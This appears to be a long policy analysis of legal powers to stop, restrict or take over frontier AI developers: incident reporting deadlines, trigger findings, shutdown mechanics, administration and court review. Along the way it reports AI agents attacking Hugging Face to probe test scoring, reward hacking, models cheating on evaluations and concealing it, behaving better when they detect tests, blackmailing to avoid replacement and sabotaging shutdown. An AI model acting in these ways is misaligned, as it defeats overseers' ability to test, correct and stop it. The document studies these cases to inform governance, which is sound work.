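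The FRONTIER Act would require an updated disclosure statement when a frontier model changed hands, so Commerce would find out who had bought it. But Commerce could not make the buyer keep serving the hospitals. For that, Congress would need to enact a trigger like the one for English water companies that cannot pay their debts, together with a power to keep the model running.

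## Establishing that a trigger has been met

The American bills and the British amendment all require an official to find that something has happened or is about to happen. Frontier developers hold most of the evidence for such a finding. If an AI agent does something dangerous, the first sign is often in the developer's logs, which automatically record what a model received, produced and did. Someone has to notice the entry, work out what it means and tell the government, which must then check the account before acting.

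### From a company's logs to an official report

OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it had ended. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its agents' role on 21 July.

The first public account was also misleading, because it described a single system that had strayed while pursuing the goal of its test. On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reported that the roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked. An official who made a finding in July would have been right about the break-in but wrong about how many agents were involved and why they attacked.

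Deadlines for reporting such events vary widely. *California SB 53* (2025) gives developers 15 days after they discover a critical safety incident. According to Perez, New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, and the EU's rules, including the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, allow two to fifteen days. H.R. 9917, the kill-switch bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow 15 days. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Moran drafted a month before he co-sponsored H.R. 9917, would allow seven.

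| Law or bill | Ordinary deadline | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours, on the same condition |
| EU rules and Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | Covered by the shorter deadlines |
| H.R. 9917 | 15 days | No separate deadline |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | Faster, as the Commerce Department decides |

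If all the American measures had applied to the Hugging Face attack and their deadlines had run from 20 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July in New York, 27 July under Moran's bill, and 4 August in California and under H.R. 9917. All these dates are well after the attack. A shorter deadline would not have helped much, because time starts to run only when the developer knows what has happened.

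Hugging Face could have warned officials sooner. California lets any member of the public report an incident, and its emergency office "may" review those reports, but it is only required to review reports from developers. For an attack like this one, requiring the office to review victims' reports would be more useful than setting a tighter deadline for the developer.

OpenAI may not have had to report the attack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that most of the incidents listed in the California, New York and Illinois laws require actual injury or enormous damage. The remaining one requires deception by the model that demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe. Officials often cannot establish that without an investigation, yet they are supposed to use the report to decide whether to investigate. Arnold and Llerena would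 let a developer send a bare notice while it deals with an incident and give details later.

California requires a report to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A developer could supply all of this without telling officials whether its agents were still running.

Employees can also report dangers. According to Perez, California and Connecticut forbid frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also keep an anonymous internal channel for reporting. The RAISE Act has no such provision. An engineer outside the safety team who finds an alarming log may have to rely on other laws for protection.

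Without a legal duty to report, developers can take months to disclose problems. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back some training of its Mythos Preview model in February after discovering reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task as intended. It had also frozen some training environments in April. These events may not have been dangerous, but outsiders had no chance to judge. Arnold, of the legal research institute LawAI, has called for mandatory reporting because voluntary reports "have proven insufficient".

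### Self-judging triggers

A company that reports on itself usually also decides whether it has crossed the legal threshold for reporting, which Perez calls a self-judging trigger. SB 53 also lets large developers define some of the thresholds. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but the state does not set the level at which a capability becomes too dangerous.

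The EU's AI Act creates a similar problem for businesses that use high-risk systems. They must suspend a system if they have reason to think it may be dangerous even when used as the provider instructs. If a hospital's triage software starts ranking urgent patients too low, nurses may notice before the provider does, but the hospital cannot inspect the underlying model to see whether the error is systematic.

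Perez would give such users access to the provider's testing records. He would also let them report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities at the same time, whereas now they must tell the provider first. If their evidence were credible, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

Developers are well placed to make the first judgement about whether a trigger has been met, because they know most about their models and can switch one off without waiting for an order. But they lose money when they switch a model off, and their knowledge may become less reliable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy anticipates that AI systems might do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments while being capable of deception. The policy recommends very high standards of evidence, which Perez considers a poor defence against a system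 that can obscure the evidence.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group ARI, would have the government set minimum standards for developers' frameworks. Developers would still write their own thresholds, but the standards would limit how lax those thresholds could be. Another proposal would build controls into AI chips so that the chips stopped working unless someone periodically renewed their authorisation. Officials could then stop a model without proving danger, because the developer would need permission to continue. As Perez notes, this works only as well as the person who decides on renewal and the evidence they have.

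### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside frontier developers, with the same access as employees and a right to publish their findings. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI followed. Perez points out that these arrangements would rest on contract. An evaluator could publish an alarming finding, but no official would have a duty to respond, and a company might end the arrangement when the contract allowed it.

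ARI would instead give the government a standing team of examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The examiners would have to report any imminent risk of severe harm that existing standards did not address, and officials could base an emergency order on that report. An incident report or a whistleblower could also prompt a special examination. To stop examiners growing too close to a company, ARI would rotate them and restrict their moves into industry jobs. Even with good access, examiners may not act, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors.

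Private evaluators may also produce evidence that officials cannot use. From 2027 to 2030, Connecticut may approve up to five organisations to check AI models against safety standards, but Perez reports that the law excludes their evidence from the state's own civil and administrative enforcement. The exclusion may encourage developers to volunteer, but it makes the scheme a poor basis for a step-in power.

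In June, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require yearly independent audits. Khan (2026) objects in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the auditors would check only whether a developer had followed its own framework. She suggests that, with about five frontier developers to assess, the government might do the work faster and more independently than a new private industry.

### What government testers can demand

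CAISI, the American testing body, receives models by agreement with developers. By May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing such agreements, according to Perez. A developer can therefore refuse to hand over a model or negotiate the terms of a test.

H.R. 9917 would let Homeland Security subpoena testimony and documents, and would require it to check that a company had carried out an order. The bill does not expressly let officials test a model themselves before deciding whether an incident has occurred.

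Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on cooperation. In July 2026 Britain had no binding AI statute, and so none that let the institute demand access to a model. The inspection clause that ministers proposed in October would give the government that power if Parliament passed it. The EU's AI Office already has the power to demand access, although the scientific panel that can alert it does not.

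OpenAI's proposal would require a CAISI evaluation before release. Khan notes, however, that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, models could therefore be released before their evaluations were finished. Anthropic's proposal would allow the government to block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Both proposals depend on tests that don't fully exist, because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control.

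### Avoidance, and models that recognise tests

A precise trigger can give a developer a reason not to look for problems, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argued about coverage. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in a duty to report that arises only from a risk assessment, if the law sets no minimum standard for assessments. SB 53 has a similar weakness. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so a developer that seldom makes such assessments has little to send. The developer's published framework partly limits this, because it must describe how the developer assesses these risks.

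Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives tries to reduce both the legal risk of reporting and the advantage of not knowing about an event. The reporting deadline would run from the time a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred. Near misses would also be reportable if only luck prevented serious harm, for instance because a user who could have misused a model had no wish to. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting law itself.

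The bill would also bar governments from using reported information to regulate the developer, but they could still use it to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. An honest report could therefore probably lead to an emergency order but not to a fine for the underlying mistake. That is reasonable if the order is short, because a developer that expected to lose its business after reporting early would have good reason not to report.

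Another weakness of thresholds based on test results is that an AI model may behave differently in a test without its developer knowing. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, knew that the company's diesel cars were programmed to cheat in emissions tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

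A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional office job where it was threatened with replacement and had compromising information about an executive. It resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of runs where it said the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent of runs where it said it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, but it makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

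The evidence from 2026 is mostly about cheating. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena recount. One model that was supposed to update a web app submitted a screenshot of a fake version. The AI Security Institute reported in July that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat and that none reliably admitted it. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while deliberate underperformance makes it look less capable.

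A statute with a capability threshold should treat a suspect test result as void instead of as a pass. The developer would have to repeat the test, and officials could meanwhile look at logs of the model's ordinary use, when it is less likely to register that it is being tested.

### Acting on an uncertain alarm

Officials will usually have to act before they are sure that a model is dangerous. Suppose they put the probability at *p*. A needless stop costs *C*, and a stop in a real emergency averts harm worth *H*. On average, ordering a stop gains *pH* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). For illustration, if *C* is $0.2 billion and *H* is $5 billion, officials should act when *p* exceeds about 3.8 per cent.

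Suppose 1 per cent of models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 2,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 99 of the 1,980 safe models. Only 18 of the 117 flagged models, or about 15 per cent, are dangerous.

That is still well above 3.8 per cent. Stopping all 117 models would avert $90 billion of harm, and the needless stops would cost about $20 billion. Each order would be justified when officials issued it, although 85 per cent would prove unnecessary. A legislature that judged officials by how many of their orders proved unnecessary would encourage them to wait too long.

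Officials can reasonably act on weaker evidence when the measure is cheaper. Suppose they could block only the model's cyber security functions. Doing so would cost $10 million if it proved needless and avert $3 billion of harm in a real emergency. The probability of an emergency required to justify acting then falls to about 0.3 per cent. The table shows the average net benefit of each measure.

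| Probability of danger | Full stop | Partial restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$96 million | $50 million |
| 5% | $60 million | $140 million |
| 15% | $580 million | $440 million |

At 5 per cent, a full stop is better than doing nothing, but the restriction is better than either. The full stop is better than the restriction only above about 9 per cent.

A reversible order also gives officials time to run a second, independent test of the same quality while the flagged model is restricted. If the second test also flagged the model, the probability of danger would rise from 15 to about 77 per cent. If it did not, the probability would fall to about 2 per cent, too low to justify a full stop. The two tests must fail for different reasons, however, because the second adds little if a model can recognise both.

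The formula depends on the probability that a model is dangerous, which may be unknown. If only 0.1 per cent of models were dangerous, the same alarm would be right less than 2 per cent of the time, and a full stop would no longer be justified. Past experience is a poor guide to new models. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that OpenAI rated its o1 model a "medium" risk in areas including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons only seven months after assessing an earlier frontier system.

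Irreversible harm is also hard to value. If officials value a possible catastrophe at $5 trillion, the required probability drops to 0.004 per cent, and they could justify stopping almost any model. Yet a modest value would ignore that nobody can undo some disasters, such as the spread of stolen weights. Legislators could allow action on weak evidence only for named irreversible dangers and only through brief, limited orders.

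### Standards of proof and who should decide

Civil courts commonly decide facts on the balance of probabilities, or whether something is more likely than not. If a statute required officials to prove to this standard that a disaster would happen, they could not act on the 15 per cent alarm, even though the figures favour a stop. The statute should instead require them to prove the risk of disaster. A judge can be confident that a sound test produced the alarm, and that the alarm implies a 15 per cent risk, without expecting a disaster.

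The standard of proof varies widely. The EU's scientific panel needs only "reason to suspect" a risk before sending an alert, while Australia's minister and the food officers in Reading must be "satisfied" that the required conditions exist. H.R. 9917 sets no standard of proof for the Secretary of Homeland Security's finding.

ARI would require a court to find "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm" before upholding an emergency order. In American administrative law, substantial evidence usually means evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate, which is less demanding than the balance of probabilities. But the wording refers to harm, so a developer could argue that evidence of a serious risk is not enough. Adding "or a material risk of such harm" would remove that argument.

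The choice of decision-maker matters as much as the standard. A minister can act quickly and must answer to the legislature, but belongs to a government that buys and promotes AI. An agency with its own testers is better placed to judge the evidence if it has access to the model. A panel of outside experts is more independent of both government and industry, but it may be slow, and the EU's panel needs a majority even to send an alert. A court is also independent and can decide within days, as one did with Bulb, but judges need experts to explain the evidence, and many of those experts work for developers.

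The work of applying the formula could be divided among three bodies. Estimating *p* is a technical task, so an agency's testers should do it. How much disruption society should accept to avoid a given harm is a political choice, which suits a minister. A court can then check whether the evidence supports the estimate. Under a similar proposal from ARI, named senior officials would take technical advice before issuing an order, and a court would examine the order soon afterwards.

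In an emergency, the technical assessment might be only a page long, but it should name its author and state how likely the danger is. A minister who did not follow it would have to explain why. A page like this would have shown who assessed the Fable 5 jailbreak.

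## Carrying out an order

An order to "shut down the model" can leave related systems running. By the time an official signs the order, the model may be running inside customer-written software on a third company's servers. That software may already have sent emails and paid invoices.

### Six places to stop an agent

An AI agent combines a model with an ordinary computer program that acts on what the model produces. When a retailer's agent pays an invoice, the model only produces a payment request as text. The program, which holds the password to the bank account, makes the payment. Perez points out that this division helps anyone trying to stop an agent, because conventional measures such as cancelling a password work on the program whatever the model produces. He identifies six places where someone could intervene.

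| What someone stops | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The developer | The program may carry out instructions it already has |
| The program's connections to tools, such as email or a bank account | The business using the agent | The program may try again or use another tool |
| The server running the program | That business or its cloud company | Someone can restart the program elsewhere |
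| The servers running the model | The developer | The program keeps running, with some actions already under way |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Existing chips keep working, since export controls restrict buying them, not using them |
| The electricity | The utility or data centre | Effects outside the building remain, and the power cut may corrupt the logs |

None of these steps recalls an email or reverses a payment. Perez would therefore require a delay before some irreversible actions take effect, such as a hold on a bank transfer before it settles.

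The July attack on Hugging Face revealed a seventh place. OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing the store would have cut the agents off from each other, though each might have continued alone.

None of the AI laws that Perez surveyed covers the servers, processors or power supply that an agent runs on. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the U.S. House, would let Homeland Security give orders only to the company that operates the AI system and sells access to it. In the retailer's case, officials could make the developer close the account but could not make the cloud company shut down the agent. If the retailer had set up a second developer's model as a backup, the agent could keep working.

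Officials could ask the other companies to help voluntarily. Perez recalls that security firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain the Conficker computer worm of 2008. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

The sequence matters too. An abrupt stop at a chemical plant can cause the explosion it was meant to prevent, so American workplace safety law allows for a shutdown "in a safe and orderly manner". For the retailer's agent, it would be sensible to cancel its bank and email passwords first, then save the logs and then stop the program. If officials stopped the model first, the program could still finish any payments waiting in its queue.

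Officials should direct their orders at controls outside the agent, because telling the agent to stop is not enough. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages. These situations were artificial, and a more realistic test found a rate of about 16 per cent. Agents can also obey too readily. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Whoever operates the outside controls therefore needs a way to check that an order is genuine.

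### A study of 1,213 incidents

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anything stops a harmful AI system. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents by what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether it could have been stopped. Where their classifications differed, Perez applied rules he had fixed in advance, and he judged some of the hardest cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

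In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions (such as a company withdrawing its own product), 58 were government orders, 41 were court orders, and 34 were cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers. Built-in technical stops, the closest thing to a kill switch, were the least common, at 32.

In 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have used an available stop but did not. In another 506, the technical means existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make someone else do so. In the remaining 126, a stop was possible, but someone would first have had to build the means. The proportions were very different for autonomous systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision.

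| Type of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not autonomous | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Autonomous | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

Perez acknowledges several limits. The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that quietly prevents harm is less likely to be reported. The two models often gave different answers about how autonomous a system was. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases where their answers had matched, he changed five.

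The figure of 506 also depends heavily on one rule. Perez told the models to treat harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. To test the rule, he reclassified 78 disputed cases as technical, which lowered the legal share from 80 to 68 per cent. But Claude had cited the rule in 331 of the 506 cases. If all of those were technical, which is an extreme assumption, the legal share would be about 28 per cent.

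The finding about autonomous systems is more relevant to frontier developers, but it rests on few cases. Of the 30 cases with no technical means of stopping the system, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. The finding still gives legislators a reason to require developers to build and maintain ways of stopping their systems, because an official's authority to intervene is of no use without them.

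### Slowing, restricting and reverting

Officials can often reduce a danger without switching off the whole model. Slowing the model gives defenders more time but does not end an attack. Disabling one capability, such as writing attack code, preserves most of the service if the developer can separate that capability from harmless ones. This is hard to do, and Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 also flagged ordinary coding requests more often.

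Going back to an earlier model may remove a new danger without cutting off customers. However, the earlier model may have the same weakness, and software that customers built for the new one may not work properly with it. The developer also has to keep the old version ready to run. Full suspension is the surest but most disruptive way to stop the developer's own service.

The kill-switch bill treats these graduated measures only as options for Homeland Security's rules. Its emergency provision lists four actions: stopping inference, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the system down. An order "may include" these, so officials could probably order others. But an order to revert to an earlier model would be useless unless the rules had already required the company to keep one ready.

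A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. That is about fifteen times the daily revenue of a system that only just meets the bill's $500 million threshold, though a much larger company might be able to afford it. Homeland Security would have to verify compliance through an audit, on-site inspection, technical records or other forensic review.

### Weights, records and copies

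Under the bill, a company that received an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of how the system has run. Investigators need the records to establish what happened and the weights to try to reproduce it. Keeping the weights also lets the company restore the service if the order proves mistaken.

This duty would start only when Homeland Security issued the order. By then, a company might have deleted useful records, perhaps only through routine housekeeping. A duty that began as soon as the company learned of the incident would close this gap.

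Preserved weights are still dangerous if someone steals them, so an order should specify where the company must keep them and who may use them. An order can instead require the company to erase the weights, but this is hard to verify. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to destroy algorithms it had built from users' facial data without their express consent, and to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Perez notes that outsiders cannot easily check such a statement, because anyone with access can copy weights quickly, and further training can make a copy hard to recognise.

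An order to the developer does not reach copies on other people's machines. California's SB 1047 reflected this limit by including altered versions of a model in a "full shutdown" only if the developer controlled them. Officials could instead issue orders to cloud companies that host the copies, or to the websites from which people download them. Perez found no AI law addressed to those websites. Such an order might slow the spread of a model, but people who had already downloaded it could keep running it on their own equipment.

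### Hospitals, banks and public bodies

A stop order that benefits the public overall may still endanger patients in a hospital that uses the model to decide whom to treat first. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, enough to sort urgent patients, authorise payments or supply water. Each sector's regulators would set the minimum. He finds no such duty in the AI laws or in existing American continuity rules, which cover emergency plans and recovery but do not require organisations to be able to work without AI.

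This proposal puts the burden on the organisation that knows which tasks cannot wait. That organisation would have to keep enough trained staff and rehearse working without the model, which costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. A cheaper precaution, which TechRepublic suggests for businesses, is a backup system that can switch to another model immediately. That works if the fault affects only one developer. But the second developer might have the same weakness, or too little computing power if thousands of customers switched at the same time.

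Regulators also need a fallback. Perez wants the supervising authority to be able to act without relying on the systems it may order stopped. If officials used a model to analyse incident reports, for example, they would lose that help as soon as they suspended the model.

The kill-switch bill would make Homeland Security consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but not when it issues an order. After an order, the company would notify users as soon as practicable, which might be after their service had stopped. Congress could require officials to weigh the disruption before each order and to give essential users a few hours' warning when the danger allowed.

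Stopping an agent does not repair the damage it has done. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from desalination plants to its own computing. Even after someone stops it, the plants take days to recover, and the population needs another source of drinking water in the meantime.

### What an administrator would need

If a developer's managers cannot or will not deal with a danger, the state might want to replace them with an administrator. The administrator would first need the passwords and cryptographic keys that control the company's systems, and people who know how to use them. The administrator would also need engineers to keep the service running and security staff to guard the model weights. Even an administrator who planned no new models would need researchers to update the safeguards on existing ones, because users keep finding ways around them.

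An administrator cannot make a developer's essential researchers stay. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years doing technical work at a frontier developer, imagines the government taking control of one by stages. In this scenario, three or four essential researchers leave in the first month. They take knowledge that nobody has written down, and their colleagues lose time reorganising. Bonuses may not keep such researchers, since many are already rich and care more about the company's mission. Those in California can join a competitor immediately because the state does not enforce non-compete agreements.

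In this scenario, investors then become reluctant to put in more money, but the company has committed to computing contracts worth billions or tens of billions of dollars on the assumption that it could keep raising funds. The government guarantees the contracts in return for board seats and more classified work. Security clearances divide the staff, development slows and customers leave. The state ends up controlling a company that is no longer among the leaders.

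Every step is plausible, but jhallard invented the details, and the sequence could fail at several points. Staff might accept an administrator who stayed for two months to fix a security failure more readily than one who told them to build weapons. The scenario is also mainly about keeping a company at the frontier, which is a bigger job than running an existing model safely for a few months. As developers automate their research, they may depend on fewer people, which jhallard thinks would make them easier for a government to control.

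Even public ownership would not give the state the researchers' unwritten knowledge or take away their right to resign.

### Nexperia

The Dutch government's intervention in the chipmaker Nexperia shows that control of a head office may not extend to operations abroad. Nexperia has its headquarters in Nijmegen, supplies chips to car makers around the world and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. In late September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that lets ministers order companies to keep goods available for an emergency. He feared that Nexperia's products might become unavailable in an emergency.

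The minister could block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, but he did not take ownership or run the factories. IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026) reports concern that knowledge and production would leave Europe, and allegations that the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, had placed large orders with another company he owned.

In October the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, then used separate powers to suspend Zhang and put Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration. Together, the state and the court now controlled almost every decision at Nexperia. According to Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026), an interim chief executive and a court-appointed director now lead the company.

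They had not gained control of the plant in China. China blocked exports of the plant's chips in October, and manufacturers including Honda had to halt production of some cars. China lifted the ban after Presidents Trump and Xi met, and in November the Dutch government gave up its control as a "show of goodwill", according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. The company remained divided, with its Chinese arm accusing head office of interrupting supplies of wafers, the silicon discs from which it makes chips, and head office saying the Chinese arm was ignoring its instructions.

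In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into possible mismanagement and kept its own measures in force. On 11 November it added measures that barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily business and required it to withdraw certain claims from a Chinese court, as Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026) reported. Penalties for disobedience could reach €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

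The court's officials now plan to find out whether investors would buy a stake in Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials deny planning to divide the company, though Wingtech claims they proposed separating the Chinese operations. Wingtech's shares fell by more than 70 per cent between the start of 2026 and 16 November, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026), though the dispute may not explain the whole decline.

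The minister's power depended on a possible chip shortage, and using it helped to cause one. Within weeks, car makers could not get the chips he had acted to keep available. That doesn't prove he was wrong to act, because Beijing chose to block the exports and nobody knows what Zhang would have done if left in charge.

An AI developer with a foreign subsidiary could split in the same way. If a data centre abroad holds a working copy of the weights, local managers might follow their own government and ignore the administrator. Nexperia's Chinese plant needed wafers from Europe, but a subsidiary that has the weights, and the software and keys to run them, needs nothing more from head office to run the model. An administrator should therefore find out where the copies are and who holds the keys before announcing the takeover, or on the same day.

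### When the developer runs out of money

A developer can also fail financially without its model doing anything dangerous. The state's task is then to keep the service running for those who depend on it, as in special administration of an English water company. The trigger would require both that the developer cannot pay its debts, or soon will not be able to, and that losing the service would seriously harm the public. Without the second condition, taxpayers might have to rescue a chatbot used for entertainment.

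Neither Perez's minimum-service duty nor the kill-switch bill would cover the developer's expenses. The guarantees in jhallard's scenario would, but jhallard is predicting what a government would do, and the scenario sets no trigger for the guarantees or limit on their cost.

Ordinary bankruptcy law already offers some protection. In the United States, a supplier generally cannot end a continuing contract just because its customer has gone bankrupt. The customer still has to pay for what it uses from then on, so an administrator would need money almost immediately.

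Stopping the training of new models would reduce the cost. Suppose a developer pays $30 million a day for computing and uses a third of it to serve customers. Paying for all of it for 90 days would cost $2.7 billion. If the administrator could end the contracts for the computing not used to serve customers, the cost would fall to $900 million, less whatever those customers paid. Serving only hospitals and other essential users would cost even less.

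An AI service is easier to rescue than a water company in one respect, because the administrator could license a copy of the model to a cloud company or another developer, which could run it on machines it already had. Legislators could prepare for this by requiring developers with many essential users to deposit the weights, the software that runs them and up-to-date instructions with a secure third party. The deposit would be another target for thieves, so it should be encrypted, with the keys held separately.

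If a bankrupt developer's model is also dangerous, the statute should let the safety regulator's order override the administrator's duty to continue the service. The administrator should still be allowed to offer essential users an earlier or restricted version if the regulator agrees that it is safe enough.

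## Review, time limits and compensation

A regulator or administrator who restricts a model needs a rule for when the restriction ends. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, sets no expiry date for an emergency order and no conditions for lifting one, so a shutdown would last until the Secretary of Homeland Security withdrew the order or a court set it aside.

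### The review clause of H.R. 9917

A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

Suppose the Secretary orders a full shutdown at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, and the company petitions the court that day. The company's model earns $500 million a year, the minimum the bill covers, or about $1.4 million a day. Anthropic's challenge to one of its supply-chain designations is a rough guide to how fast the court might act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit on 9 March 2026. Thirty days later, the court refused to suspend the designation. It had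 agreed to expedite the case, but didn't rule until 25 September, 200 days after the petition.

| Date | Event | Revenue lost | What the court could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Order takes effect | None yet | Prevent nearly all the loss |
| 3 March | Last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider | $3 million | Restore the service before most customers leave |
| 8 March | Secretary's decision due | $10 million | Restore the service, though some customers may have signed with rivals |
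| 31 March | Court rules on suspending the order | $41 million | Restore the service to the customers who remain |
| 30 April | Last day to petition the court | $82 million | Accept a case from a company that has not yet sued |
| 17 September | Final ruling | $274 million | Cancel the order, perhaps after newer models have overtaken this one |

The court could not compensate the company for lost revenue at any of these points, because American law generally lets a company ask a court to set aside an agency's decision but not to award damages for it. To avoid the loss, the company would need an early stay, a court order that suspends the government's order while the case continues. The bill does not forbid a stay. Judges would weigh the company's chance of winning, the harm it would suffer without a stay, the harm to others and the public interest. The last two factors would often weigh against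 a company accused of creating a catastrophic danger.

The clause also lets the official who issued the order decide whether to reconsider it, and the bill sets no standard for the court to apply. The 60 days run from the order even if the company has asked the Secretary to reconsider it. In that case, the government could argue that the company's court case is premature until the Secretary replies.

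The worst gap affects a developer that repairs its model on day 61, when it has its best argument against the order but has missed both deadlines. The developer could ask the Secretary to lift the order and sue under general administrative law if refused, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to answer. The bill does require notice and an opportunity for a hearing before the Secretary imposes a fine, even though a fine may cost the company far less than the shutdown.

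### Acting without a statute

American courts would also apply the Constitution, whatever the bill provides. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* recounts that the steel companies sued and that the Supreme Court, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, found the seizure unlawful. No statute authorized it, and Congress had declined five years earlier to give presidents such a power.

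Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual test of presidential power. That power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent and weakest when the act conflicts with what Congress has decided. A closed list of AI triggers would therefore weaken the president's authority to act in cases outside the list. A president who seized a developer today would argue that Congress has been silent. If Congress had made its list exclusive, as the FRONTIER Act would for catastrophic risk, a seizure the list didn't cover would leave the president in the weakest position.

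*Youngstown* does not settle every case, because a president can usually point to some statute. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld presidential orders ending lawsuits against Iran, although no statute expressly authorised this, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. Courts can also apply *Youngstown* only if a company is willing to sue. Lawfare notes that the government is unlikely to be sued over a stake in a company that formally consented, even under duress. A lawsuit is similarly unlikely when a developer delays a release at officials' request.

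### A hearing before or after the order

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of liberty or property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a hearing beforehand. As Mark and Scher explain in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), courts weigh three factors: the importance of the private interest; the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards; and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards.

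In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he was likely to be liable. But the Court has let officials seize diseased food and hear the owner afterwards. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an imminently dangerous AI model more like diseased food than like a driver's licence.

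The rulings on Anthropic show how much can depend on urgency. In August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the Defense Department should have warned the company, disclosed its unclassified evidence and allowed at least a written reply before acting. A letter from Anthropic could have corrected the department's mistaken belief that the company had backdoor access to Claude.

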